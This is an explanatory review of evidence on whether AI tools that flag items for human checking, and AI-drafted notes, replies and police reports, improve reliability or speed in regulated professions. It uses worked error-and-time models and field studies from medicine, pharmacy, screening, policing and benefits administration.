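# Do AI tools that flag items for human checking improve reliability more than speed in regulated professional work?

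## What is a flagging tool, and how are reliability and speed measured?

In many licensed professions, AI software now does part of the work that a named person signs for. Some of this software produces a finished draft, meaning AI-written text that a person has to review and approve. An ambient scribe, for instance, records a conversation between a doctor and a patient and turns it into a clinical note or letter. The draft may contain errors or leave something out, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists missing critical information among the clinical hazards.

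Other software leaves the writing to the professional. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which a large language model checks the patient record each time the clinician moves on from a field such as diagnosis or medication. The tool then shows a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to change their decision. In one case from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician had entered bacterial tonsillitis as the diagnosis, but the blood count in the same record pointed to anaemia. The tool flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

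A flagging tool, such as AI Consult, is software that marks items or passages for a person to check and leaves the decision to that person. Whether such tools reduce errors more than they save time depends heavily on how people use them and on what researchers count.

### Where the flag sits

The evidence covers three arrangements. In one, the tool flags parts of AI-written text. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 42 professional post-editors (people who correct machine translations) worked on texts with the likely errors highlighted. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) marked a language model's answers to medical questions at several levels of detail: red shading on single words, a score for each reasoning step, or one score for the whole answer. In this arrangement, the person reviews a finished draft, and the marks suggest where to look.

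Other tools flag possible problems in the professional's own work. AI Consult does this, as do the older alerts in prescribing software that warn of a drug interaction or an allergy. The professional has already done the job in the usual way, so if the tool misses something, the work should be about as good as it would have been without the tool, unless the professional has come to rely on it.

Flags can also sort whole cases by how much human attention they need. In breast screening programmes where two radiologists normally read every mammogram, software can score each examination and leave the low-scoring ones unflagged, so that only one radiologist reads them.

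Most items carry no flag under any of these arrangements, so it matters a good deal whether a professional still checks them. In a full check, the professional checks every item, flagged or not, while in a flag-only check they check only the flagged items.

Professionals in regulated work may not be free to check only the items a tool flags. A named person signs the prescription, legal opinion or audit report and is responsible for anything missed, including errors the software didn't flag. That person may also have a duty to check everything. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes users of a scribe accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record and requires them to check the notes every time. A clinician who must follow that instruction cannot save time by reading only the highlighted sentences, however good the highlights are.

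### Counting errors

An invented example shows how the usual measures relate. A pharmacy runs 1,000 prescriptions through a flagging tool, and 20 contain an error.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 16 | 4 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 |

The four errors without a flag are misses, and the 49 flags on sound prescriptions are false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the tool catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it leaves unflagged, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Flag precision is the share of flags that mark a real error, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. A buyer who saw only the first two percentages would probably not guess that about three in four flags are wrong. The four misses are among the 935 unflagged prescriptions, so a pharmacist who checks only flagged prescriptions will not see them.

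These figures describe the tool alone. Reliability should be measured on the signed work, after the person has responded to the flags. If a pharmacist dismisses half of the correct flags, the joint sensitivity of pharmacist and tool falls well below 80%. A pharmacist who does a full check may raise it above 80%.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which items are wrong. In mammography, biopsies and years of follow-up provide that knowledge. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) could therefore define a miss as a visible cancer that the radiologist reported as negative, and a false alarm as a known-negative mammogram that the radiologist reported as abnormal. Most professional work has no equally firm way to identify errors. To evaluate AI Consult in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues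 (2025) gave visit records to 108 physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool. The physicians rated the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment on five-point scales, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. A second physician rated about a quarter of the visits so that the researchers could measure how far the raters agreed.

An error in this sense is a physician's opinion of a record. This is a reasonable measure, and perhaps the only practical one at this scale. But AI Consult also prompts clinicians about gaps in their notes, such as missing vital signs, so a better score for history-taking could partly reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

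A plain count of errors also gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a tenfold overdose. Severity-weighted error gives more weight to mistakes that could do more harm. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which physicians checked AI-written notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (invented content) and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by how much harm they thought it could cause if nobody corrected it.

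Harm to the patient or client has to be measured separately from errors, because a better record or decision does not always lead to a better outcome. A correct flag helps a patient only if the clinician changes the treatment, the patient follows it, and the change makes a difference to the illness. Many infections clear up either way, and a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose later. In law, a brief with a corrected citation can still lose. Penda's staff telephone consenting patients eight days after the visit to ask whether they feel better, and OpenAI reports these answers separately from the errors. Such data are crude and incomplete. Korom and colleagues had structured outcome data for fewer than four visits in ten. If few patients do badly under any care, a study also needs a very large number of patients to detect a difference. Most research on flagging tools therefore measures only errors,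 and a reduction in errors is evidence of less harm only to the extent that those errors would have hurt somebody.

### Counting time

The most common measure of speed is time per item, the minutes a professional spends on one note, contract or scan. The figure depends on which steps are timed. With an ambient scribe, a doctor may need a few minutes to edit the draft, but the time to a final note also includes opening the product, waiting for the draft and often pasting it into the record. *For the record*, a review of these products in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes editing time from time to a final note and says that measurements of the editing burden are uncommon.

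Flags also take time, since somebody has to open, read and accept or dismiss them. Users can lose a few seconds even when no flag appears. An early version of AI Consult displayed nothing when the model found no problem, so clinicians would wait in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick to stop this.

Workload is the total professional time or number of readings across all items, and it can change differently from time per item. In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, Rotenstein and colleagues studied scribes at five US academic institutions. They measured clinicians' documentation time and total time in the electronic record, both per eight scheduled hours. Comparing the two shows whether clinicians spend the time saved on notes on other work in the record. In screening, workload can fall by nearly half without any radiologist reading faster, if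 one radiologist instead of two reads most cases.

Turnaround is the time from a case's arrival to its result. It matters a great deal to the patient or client, but it is a poor measure of professional labour. For example, software that moves an urgent scan to the front of the queue shortens the turnaround for that scan without changing how long the radiologist works.

### What "more" could mean

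Percentage reductions in errors and in time have no common unit, so a tool that cuts errors by 15% and time by 10% has not necessarily improved reliability more than speed. One could convert both into money, but the answer would then depend on the price somebody puts on a missed cancer. A percentage reduction also does not show how many errors a tool prevents. Cutting errors from 2 per hundred items to 1 is a 50% reduction but spares one item in a hundred, while cutting them from 40 to 34 is a 15% reduction and spares six. Korom and colleagues therefore also give a "number needed to treat", which here means the number of visits with the tool for each visit that avoids an error.

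It seems more useful to hold either time or errors constant and measure the change in the other. We can then ask whether professionals make fewer errors when they spend no longer on the work, or finish sooner when they miss no more than before. Only studies that measured both errors and time can support an answer, although the trade-off between the two follows from fairly simple arithmetic.

The answer also depends on the comparison. A translator with a highlighted machine translation may well be faster than a translator who starts from a blank page, and slower than one who has the same machine translation without highlights. A researcher could report the highlights as a saving or as a cost, and both reports would be correct. Three comparisons recur in the evidence:

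- Unaided work. At Penda, half of the clinicians in each clinic had AI Consult, by random allocation, and their colleagues did not. For the colleagues the software ran in "shadow mode": it logged the alerts that it would have raised and displayed none of them. The researchers could thus compare visits that would have drawn a red alert in both groups.
- The AI draft without flags. Villavicencio and colleagues gave a baseline group the same AI answers with no marks of uncertainty. This isolates the effect of the marks. It cannot show whether a marked AI answer is better than no AI answer.
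- Two human checkers. This is the natural standard in screening programmes with double reading.

The last of these affects whether a gain counts as speed or reliability. If one radiologist with a tool finds as many cancers as two radiologists without it, the whole gain counts as speed. A radiologist who already worked alone might find more cancers with the same tool but save no time, in which case the whole gain would count as reliability.

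### How people respond to flags, and how researchers test them

Misses and false alarms also affect how people use the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own check. Mosier and colleagues, whose definition is repeated in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where a person overlooks a problem because the system did not detect it, and commission errors, where a person follows the system into a mistake. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* also describes the related idea of automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when they have several tasks at once, when their shift is nearly over and when the system has generally been reliable, so an accurate tool's rare misses can be harder to catch.

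Alert fatigue is the growing tendency to dismiss alerts when many of them are unhelpful. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, separate two mechanisms. In cognitive overload, the clinician has too many alerts and too little time to tell which are informative. In desensitisation, the clinician responds less and less to an alert because it has become familiar. Fewer useless alerts would relieve overload, while a new design might be enough to restore attention to a familiar alert. Whoever sets the threshold for a flag has to weigh both tendencies, because a low threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms. In early testing at Penda, red alerts fired too often for missing parts of the patient's history, and the team chose a more lenient standard.

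Researchers often test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in advance, which makes catches and misses easy to count. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a similar experiment in which the errors were planted in the tool's alerts. The same participants prescribed in some scenarios with alerts that were deliberately missing or false, and in others with no alert system, and the researchers compared the errors under the two conditions.

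The method has limits, as two papers on AI systems that review scientific manuscripts show. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used 100 errors in ten papers and notes that such a test does not measure false alarms. Its first set of errors was also too easy, and making better ones required deleting text so that the reviewer had to notice what was missing. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model wrote the planted contradictions, and the paper notes that unnatural wording may make them easier to spot than genuine mistakes. A test can measure false alarms if it includes plenty of sound items, as Evans and colleagues did by using 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that did not.

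That ratio is far from the one in real work, where about 0.3% of screening mammograms show a cancer. At that rate, a laboratory study would need more than 16,000 mammograms to include 50 cancers, too many for a volunteer to read. Researchers in other fields face the same constraint. Villavicencio and colleagues used eight questions, and the AI's answers to four of them were wrong. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying that study's figures directly to practice.

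A high error rate distorts the results in at least two ways. People tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, which *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* calls the low prevalence effect, so a laboratory study may overstate how much a reviewer would catch on an ordinary day. A high error rate also raises the precision of the flags. If half of the 1,000 prescriptions in the earlier example were wrong, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would raise 400 correct flags and 25 false alarms. Flag precision would rise from about 25% to 94%, and the pharmacist would have little reason to tire of the alerts.

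Planting known cases in live work avoids most of this. Evans and colleagues added their 100 mammograms to the normal workflow of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that the share of cancers rose only to about 1%. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report. The team had to invent names, numbers and histories for every patient and keep each case out of the official results, which is probably why most researchers settle for laboratory studies.

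## When does a flag reduce errors, and when does it reduce time?

The same flags can make a professional's work more accurate or much quicker, depending mainly on what happens to unflagged items. A small illustrative model with hypothetical numbers shows how.

### The model

Suppose a professional is responsible for a batch of items, a few of which contain an error.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
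|---|---|---|
| n | number of items | 1,000 |
| p | share of items with an error | 2% |
| h | chance that an unaided check catches an error | 80% |
| s | sensitivity of the tool | 90% |
| f | share of sound items that the tool flags | 5% |
| g | chance that the professional fixes a flagged error | 95% |
| t | minutes per check | 1 |
| u | extra minutes per flag | 2 |

The tool raises F = n[ps + (1 − p)f] flags. The first term counts the correct flags and the second the false alarms.

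An unaided check leaves np(1 − h) errors and takes nt minutes. In a full check with flags, an error survives if the tool and the professional both miss it, or if the tool flags it and the professional doesn't fix it, perhaps because they dismiss the flag. This check leaves np[(1 − s)(1 − h) + s(1 − g)] errors and takes nt + uF minutes. In a flag-only check, nobody looks for the errors the tool missed, so np(1 − sg) errors remain and the check takes (t + u)F minutes.

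Suppose a tool screens 1,000 prescriptions, 20 of them wrong, and is a little more sensitive than the one in the earlier pharmacy example. It flags 18 of the 20 errors and 49 correct prescriptions, for a total of 67 flags.

| Way of working | Errors left, on average | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided check | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| Full check with flags | 1.3 | 1,134 |
| Flag-only check | 2.9 | 201 |

The full check removes about two-thirds of the remaining errors but takes 13% longer. With the flag-only check, the pharmacist spends 80% less time and still lets through about a quarter fewer errors than before. The same tool therefore improves only reliability in the first case and mostly speed in the second.

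### The break-even points

A full check with flags avoids nps(g − h) more errors than an unaided check. It therefore reduces errors whenever the professional is more likely to fix a flagged error than to find the same error alone, even if the tool misses many errors. It can't save time in this model, because every flag adds minutes. In practice, it could save time only if the flags let the professional check each item faster.

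Flag-only checking saves time as long as the tool flags less than t/(t + u) of the items, here one in three. The condition for reducing errors is stricter, because sg has to exceed h. The tool's sensitivity therefore has to exceed h/g, here about 84%. The tool in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 80%, so a flag-only check would leave 4.8 errors, more than the 4 that the pharmacist leaves without any tool. A full check with the same tool would leave 1.6. If a professional already catches more than 95% of errors alone, no tool could make flag-only checking reduce errors in this example, since the professional would fix only 95% of errors even if the tool flagged them all.

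A more sensitive tool helps flag-only checking more than it helps the full check. If the tool caught every error, the number left would fall from 2.9 to 1 with flag-only checking and from 1.3 to 1 with the full check. If instead the pharmacist fixed 99% of flagged errors, up from 95%, the full check would leave about 0.6. Someone who plans to keep the full check might therefore do better to buy a tool with clearer flags than a more sensitive one.

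Whether a full check is worth the extra time depends on how serious the errors it prevents are. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes reporting a break-even cost, which is the loss per escaped error, in minutes, at which two ways of working come out equal. In the example, the full check takes 134 minutes more than the unaided check and avoids 2.7 errors, so it is worthwhile if an error would lose more than about 50 minutes later. It takes 933 minutes more than the flag-only check and avoids 1.6 errors, which raises the break-even cost to about 583 minutes, nearly ten hours. By that measure, the full check is worth choosing over the flag-only check if the errors are as serious as a tenfold overdose, but not if they are as minor as a misspelt street name.

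### If attention to unflagged items drops

The pharmacist may check unflagged prescriptions less carefully than this example has assumed so far. Only about one in 470 of them is wrong, compared with one in 50 across the whole batch, and experiments suggest that when a tool directs readers' attention, they look less carefully elsewhere. If the chance of catching an unflagged error falls from 80% to 50%, the full check leaves 1.9 errors instead of 1.3. It may still take 1,134 minutes if the pharmacist opens every prescription but reads it less carefully. If the pharmacist caught no unflagged errors, 2.9 errors would remain, the same as under a flag-only check.

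Only a good tool can make up for this loss. At 60% sensitivity, the full check leaves 2.2 errors at full attention and 4.6 when attention drops to 50%, which is more than with no tool.

Some loss of attention may be sensible. Lijo models a worker who checks an AI draft for as long as the expected benefit justifies the time. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten and letting it through loses 600, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a more accurate AI shortens checking but does not change the rate of escaped errors. Lijo reports that this result holds exactly only under particular assumptions about how errors are found. A more robust result is that overestimating the AI's accuracy never makes a worker finish later or let through fewer errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When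 told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

An organisation that relies on a full check would therefore need to measure attention to unflagged items separately. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting errors where natural ones are too rare, and testing people on the kind of case they would face if the automated checker failed.

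### Errors differ

The model multiplies the tool's miss rate by the professional's, which assumes that their misses are independent. They may not be, because a faint or unusual error can be hard for both to catch. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) analyses this problem for software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The chance that reader and software both overlook a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive if they tend to fail on the same cases. In the pharmacy example, suppose the pharmacist still catches 80% of errors overall but only 30% of those the tool misses. The full check then leaves 2.3 errors rather than 1.3.

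A tool's average sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to its value. In an invented but realistic example, Strigini and colleagues assumed nine easy cancers for every difficult one. Readers using the software missed 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowered the readers' miss rate only to 18.7%, because readers found most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowered it to 17.1%.

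Other errors do not show up in the documents the tool checks. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on food assistance payments in the United States, where states with an error rate of 6% or more will soon have to pay part of the benefits themselves. The simulated AI flagged 80% of the errors visible in the case documents, such as wages copied wrongly from a payslip, but never flagged income the applicant had not reported. Staff needed five minutes per flag and corrected 80% of the real errors they reviewed, whereas an ordinary check of one part of a case took ten minutes and succeeded half the time.

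Of the 27 jurisdictions that started with an error rate of 6% or more, 19 fell below 6% when staff checked only the flagged cases, and 26 did when staff also made ordinary checks of the unflagged cases. In California, checking the flagged cases was enough, and getting below 6% without flags took about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, the error rate was still too high after staff had checked every flagged case.

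These results depend on assumptions about an AI system that nobody has yet tested on the task, and the assumptions favour flags on both time and success. Even so, flags alone correct more errors than ordinary checking only if the AI can detect more than about 78% of errors, because staff fix 64% of the detectable errors when they check flags and 50% of all errors when they check everything the ordinary way. When Chohlas-Wood varied the kinds of error that the AI could detect, the number of jurisdictions that flags alone brought below 6% ranged from 14 to 27.

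Severity can reverse the ranking of the methods. Suppose that two of the 20 wrong prescriptions are dangerous and that each does as much harm as 20 ordinary errors. If the tool misses exactly those two, a flag-only check leaves as much harm as 41 ordinary errors and an unaided check leaves as much as about 12, even though the flag-only check leaves fewer errors. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order of review should depend on the likely impact of an error, the cost of the review and whether the reviewer can do anything about the problem, as well as the chance that the item is wrong.

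The error rate, p, also changes over time. A change in p alone doesn't affect which method leaves fewer errors, because the condition s > h/g doesn't contain p, but it does affect how useful the flags are. If better prescribing software cut the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, the tool would still raise about 52 flags per thousand prescriptions, and fewer than 4% of them would be correct. The full check would then take about 380 extra minutes for each error it avoided, instead of 50. If the error rate instead rose to 10%, say because a new clinic sends its prescriptions, a flag-only check would leave 14.5 errors per thousand prescriptions instead of 2.9. The number of flags would only double, so the pharmacist might not realise how much the error rate had risen.

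### Software that passes cases to a person

Since about 1970, computer scientists have studied a method similar to flag-only checking, under the names "reject option" and "selective prediction". The software answers the cases it is confident about and hands over the rest. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the central trade-off as one between coverage, the share of cases the software handles, and accuracy on those cases. Under a flag-only check, the pharmacy tool covers 93.3% of prescriptions, and 0.2% of those are wrong. A full check does not fit this scheme, because a person also sees the cases the software covers.

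Hendrickx and colleagues also separate two reasons for handing over a case. It may be ambiguous, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. A tool built to detect ambiguity will not necessarily detect novelty, so it could fail to flag the prescriptions from a new clinic, even though their novelty makes them risky.

In the classic version of the problem, handing over a case carries the same fixed penalty whoever receives it. Work on "learning to defer" takes account of the person's ability. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that the best rule for avoiding mistakes is to hand over a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software. The software should therefore keep a case it is uncertain about if the expert would do even worse. They also show that the software should be trained together with this rule,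 so that it can concentrate on the cases the expert finds hard. Strigini and colleagues' example of the difficult cancers also supports concentrating on those cases.

Few experiments measure both accuracy and time under such a rule. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid US adults recruited online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, supplied the probability that it was true. Participants who saw this probability and judged every statement themselves were right 72.3% of the time and took 44.6 seconds per statement. The researchers then let the AI decide wherever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and gave participants only the remaining statements. Accuracy rose to 74.9%, and human time fell by an average of 24.5 seconds across all statements.

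In this study, less human checking was both faster and more accurate. That cannot happen in the model above, which assumes that a check never turns a sound item into a wrong one. The participants often made this mistake because they trusted their own judgement too much and overrode the AI when it was confident and right. They were laypeople, and the AI alone was right only about 73% of the time, so the figures are weak evidence about pharmacists. But the same mistake could matter in a pharmacy, where nearly all the items are sound. If the pharmacist wrongly altered one sound prescription in 500 during each check, the full check would leave about 3.3 errors and the flag-only check 3.0.

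In the experiment, participants without AI help did only slightly better on statements the AI was confident about than on the others, so the overlap between human and AI errors was small in this task.

Another problem, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) builds into its analysis, is that the software receives human feedback only on the cases it passes on. Similarly, when people check only flagged items, nobody learns about the tool's misses unless they cause trouble later. Checking a random sample of unflagged items would reveal them, but the sample must be large. By the statistical rule that Lijo uses, a pharmacist would have to check about 600 unflagged prescriptions and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% are wrong.

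### Choosing the threshold

Most tools score each item, and somebody decides how high the score must be to raise a flag. If the score reliably estimates the probability that an item is wrong, then how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm determines the threshold.

Suppose an escaped error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. If the pharmacist checks only flagged items, each flag takes three minutes, whether or not it is correct. Flagging a wrong item gives a 95% chance of a correction, which saves 570 minutes on average. Flagging therefore saves time overall if the probability of an error exceeds 3/570, or about 0.5%. If the pharmacist checks every item, a flag adds only two minutes, but it raises the chance of correcting an error only from 80% to 95%. This saves 90 minutes on average when the item is wrong, so the threshold is 2/90, or about 2.2%.

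The same tool needs a threshold about four times as high when a professional still checks everything. If attention to unflagged items drops to 50%, the threshold should fall to about 0.7%. A supplier who doesn't know how the customer will treat unflagged items can't choose the threshold well.

The calculation treats g as fixed, which is optimistic because, with a lower threshold, alert fatigue may reduce the share of correct flags that the pharmacist acts on. If g fell to 80%, flags under a full check would take time without preventing any errors. Separately, if a miss cost a hundred times as much, the flag-only threshold would be about 0.005%, and the tool would have to flag almost everything.

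Many organisations cannot put a figure on the harm of a miss, which the cost-based rule requires. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out two alternatives. The first sets an acceptable error rate for the cases the software decides and sends as few cases as possible to people. The second sets the share of cases the software must decide and minimises its errors on them. A regulator would probably prefer the first, while a hospital with a set number of radiologists may have to use the second. Where screening programmes drop only the second reading of low-scoring mammograms, a person still sees every examination.

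An organisation has to choose the threshold before it knows where the errors are, whichever rule it follows. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, reports the share of output that a person must still inspect, but calculates it for a threshold chosen with knowledge of the actual errors, and calls the result a lower bound that no reviewer can achieve. A supplier's estimate of the time saved deserves the same caution if the supplier tuned the threshold on the same cases it used for testing.

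## How well do professionals check finished AI text without flags?

The value of a flag depends on how many errors the professional would catch without it, which is 80% for the pharmacist in the earlier example. When a finished draft has no flags, the only real safeguard is for the professional to check all of it. To judge how well that works, we need to know what share of the draft's errors the professional catches, and whether reading and correcting the draft takes less time than writing the text. Most of the research measures time, and only a few experiments come close to measuring the share of errors caught.

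### Replies to patients

Some hospitals' record systems now draft a reply when a patient sends a question online. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital as they answered 919 messages in 2024. The clinicians could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank reply, and had to review every reply before sending it. The table gives median times, so the steps don't add up exactly to the totals.

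| | Blank reply | Draft, under 10% of wording kept | Draft, at least 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 390 | 302 | 227 |
| Reading before starting | 34 s | 54 s | 53 s |
| Writing or editing | 88 s | 100 s | 74 s |
| Total | 157 s | 171 s | 153 s |
| Words sent | 34 | 37 | 54 |

Clinicians who kept a fair part of the draft spent 14 seconds less on writing but 19 seconds more on reading. Their total time was not significantly different from the time spent on replies written from scratch.

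Clinicians also have to read a draft to decide whether to keep it, and they deleted most of the text in more than half of the drafts they started from before sending the reply. Weighted by how often each outcome occurred, the two totals average about 163 seconds for a reply that started from a draft, slightly longer than for one that started blank. This estimate is crude because it averages medians and some clinicians may have opened the draft by accident. Clinicians also chose when to use a draft, and they may have started from blank for a different kind of question. Replies that kept more of the draft were about 60% longer, so these clinicians sent more text in the same time, but patients weren't asked whether they wanted it.

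Other field studies found similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In one, by Tai-Seale and colleagues, primary care physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. In another, Garcia and colleagues gave drafts to 162 clinicians, who used only about a fifth of them. The clinicians' reading and writing times did not change, but they reported a lower task load and less exhaustion. A larger review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, found that time savings were inconsistent across 35 studies and that clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it.

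Some results favor finished drafts. According to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, researchers at NYU found that drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply, though they warned that reviewing and editing might cancel out the saving. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Tailor and colleagues with 13 retina specialists. Answers that a specialist and GPT-4 produced together received the best ratings for quality, and the specialists reported that these answers took less time than writing their own. But the specialists estimated the times themselves, and the researchers had made up the 21 questions, which were general, so a specialist could presumably judge a draft without opening a medical record.

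Most of these studies used GPT-4, which is now an old model. Newer models probably write drafts that need fewer edits, which would reduce the 74 seconds of editing more than the 53 seconds of reading. *AI drafts for patient portal replies*, by the Dartmouth College research centre C4TBH, describes a more recent analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations. The researchers concluded in 2026 that drafts may not consistently reduce clinicians' burden and could sometimes add editing work.

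### Clinical notes

A blank reply to a patient has a median of 34 words, so a draft can't save much typing. A clinical note is usually longer, and ambient scribes do seem to save time. The size of the saving varies a great deal between studies:

- *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians in which scribes cut documentation by a median of 2.6 minutes per appointment.
- In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, physicians spent about 73 seconds less per patient on documentation when they used a scribe, a reduction of 28%. Nobody assigned the scribe at random, and the estimate adjusts for differences between patients.
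- *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* reports on a group of 3,442 physicians. Those who used a scribe cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit, but colleagues without one also became faster, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes.

In the last comparison, the scribe might explain only about 12 seconds. Without the comparison group, the estimate would have been 30 seconds.

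Time saved on the note also doesn't always shorten the working day. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated primary care visits, in which documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%. The whole encounter, including review of the AI's note, was shorter on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* summarises a multisite study in which clinicians with a scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record per eight scheduled hours with patients, or just under 3% of that time. They saw about one extra patient every two weeks.

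The same review describes a randomised trial of two commercial scribes, DAX and Nabla. Both improved clinicians' well-being scores, and DAX also lowered their task load. These benefits are distinct from speed and reliability, and clinicians could feel better even if their notes contained errors.

The time savings are similarly hard to interpret, because a clinician who signs the AI's note after a glance will show a larger saving than one who checks it carefully against what the patient said. Without a count of errors in the signed notes, we can't tell how much of the saving came from good drafts and how much from hasty reading. Clinicians also make mistakes in notes they write themselves, so a fair test would count those errors too. The review mentions invented and omitted content in AI notes as a reason to keep evaluating their quality. Because NHS England says to check every note, only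 the time still saved after a careful reading would count as a proper saving.

### Police reports

A police report is a good test of how well professionals check finished AI drafts, because an officer has to vouch for the report and prosecutors and courts later rely on it. Draft One, made by the body-camera manufacturer Axon, transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses an OpenAI language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer then reviews and edits the draft and confirms its accuracy under oath.

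*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Half used Axon's Draft One and the rest wrote reports as usual. Across 755 reports, the time between opening a report and submitting it did not differ significantly between the two groups. An analysis of about 6,000 reports over a full year also found no significant difference. Axon's publicity had quoted an officer who said the product cut report writing by 82%.

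The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes, but it was too uncertain to be of much use, probably because some reports stayed open for many hours. After the researchers removed the 5% of reports that took longest, those written with AI took about 3 minutes longer, on an average of 47 minutes. The margin of error runs from a saving of about 4 minutes to a loss of about 10. A small saving is possible, but not one close to 82%.

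Adams and colleagues suggest that the narrative may be too small a part of the job. Officers also enter data on every witness, suspect and piece of evidence, and many already start from templates. Review time could be another reason. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and according to the digital rights group EFF, the deputy chief said that reviewing drafts had cut into the time saved. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that opposes AI-written police reports, quotes Adams on a 2025 evaluation in which a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

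Draft One gives officers an incomplete report. According to Axon, the software leaves gaps the officer must fill in, can include deliberate errors for the officer to correct, and lets departments set how much of the report the officer has to write.

A forced blank is in effect a flag for an omission. A transcript contains only what the microphone picked up, so a blank might be for something nobody said aloud, such as what the officer saw through a car window. The officer can't overlook the gap, because the report isn't complete until someone fills it. This seems a sensible way to handle missing information, but it takes time, and Adams and colleagues think filling in the blanks may not differ much from filling in a template. The blanks also don't prompt the officer to check the sentences between them, which the officer may approve without reading.

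The deliberate errors planted in live work are meant to address that problem. An officer who leaves one in has clearly not read the passage. Removing one is weaker evidence of careful reading, especially if the error is absurd enough to find by skimming. The trial measured only how long reports took, so it doesn't show whether either safeguard helps officers catch real mistakes.

A supervisor has to approve police reports, which gives them a second check. In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 92 experienced supervisors 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them written with Draft One, without saying which. The supervisors could not tell which reports were written with AI. They rated the AI reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile, but they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

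The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because it was one of several ratings, the overall quality score did not differ reliably, and the supervisors were judging how accurate a report seemed. The approvals are more worrying because supervisors also rated the AI reports as less complete, as one would expect of text based on a transcript, yet this made no visible difference to their decisions. With only 20 AI reports, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in approvals. Still, the supervisors turned down nearly four reports in five, so a habit of approving everything can't explain the result.

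### Why the errors are hard to find

Even a good reviewer may miss too many errors when the errors are serious. In a study by Chen and colleagues, which Hu and colleagues summarise, radiation oncologists assessed GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients and found that about 7% posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, a thousand drafts would include about 70 dangerous ones, and physicians who caught 95% of them would still send three or four. A current model may produce dangerous drafts much less often, but physicians might then catch a smaller share of them because of the low prevalence effect.

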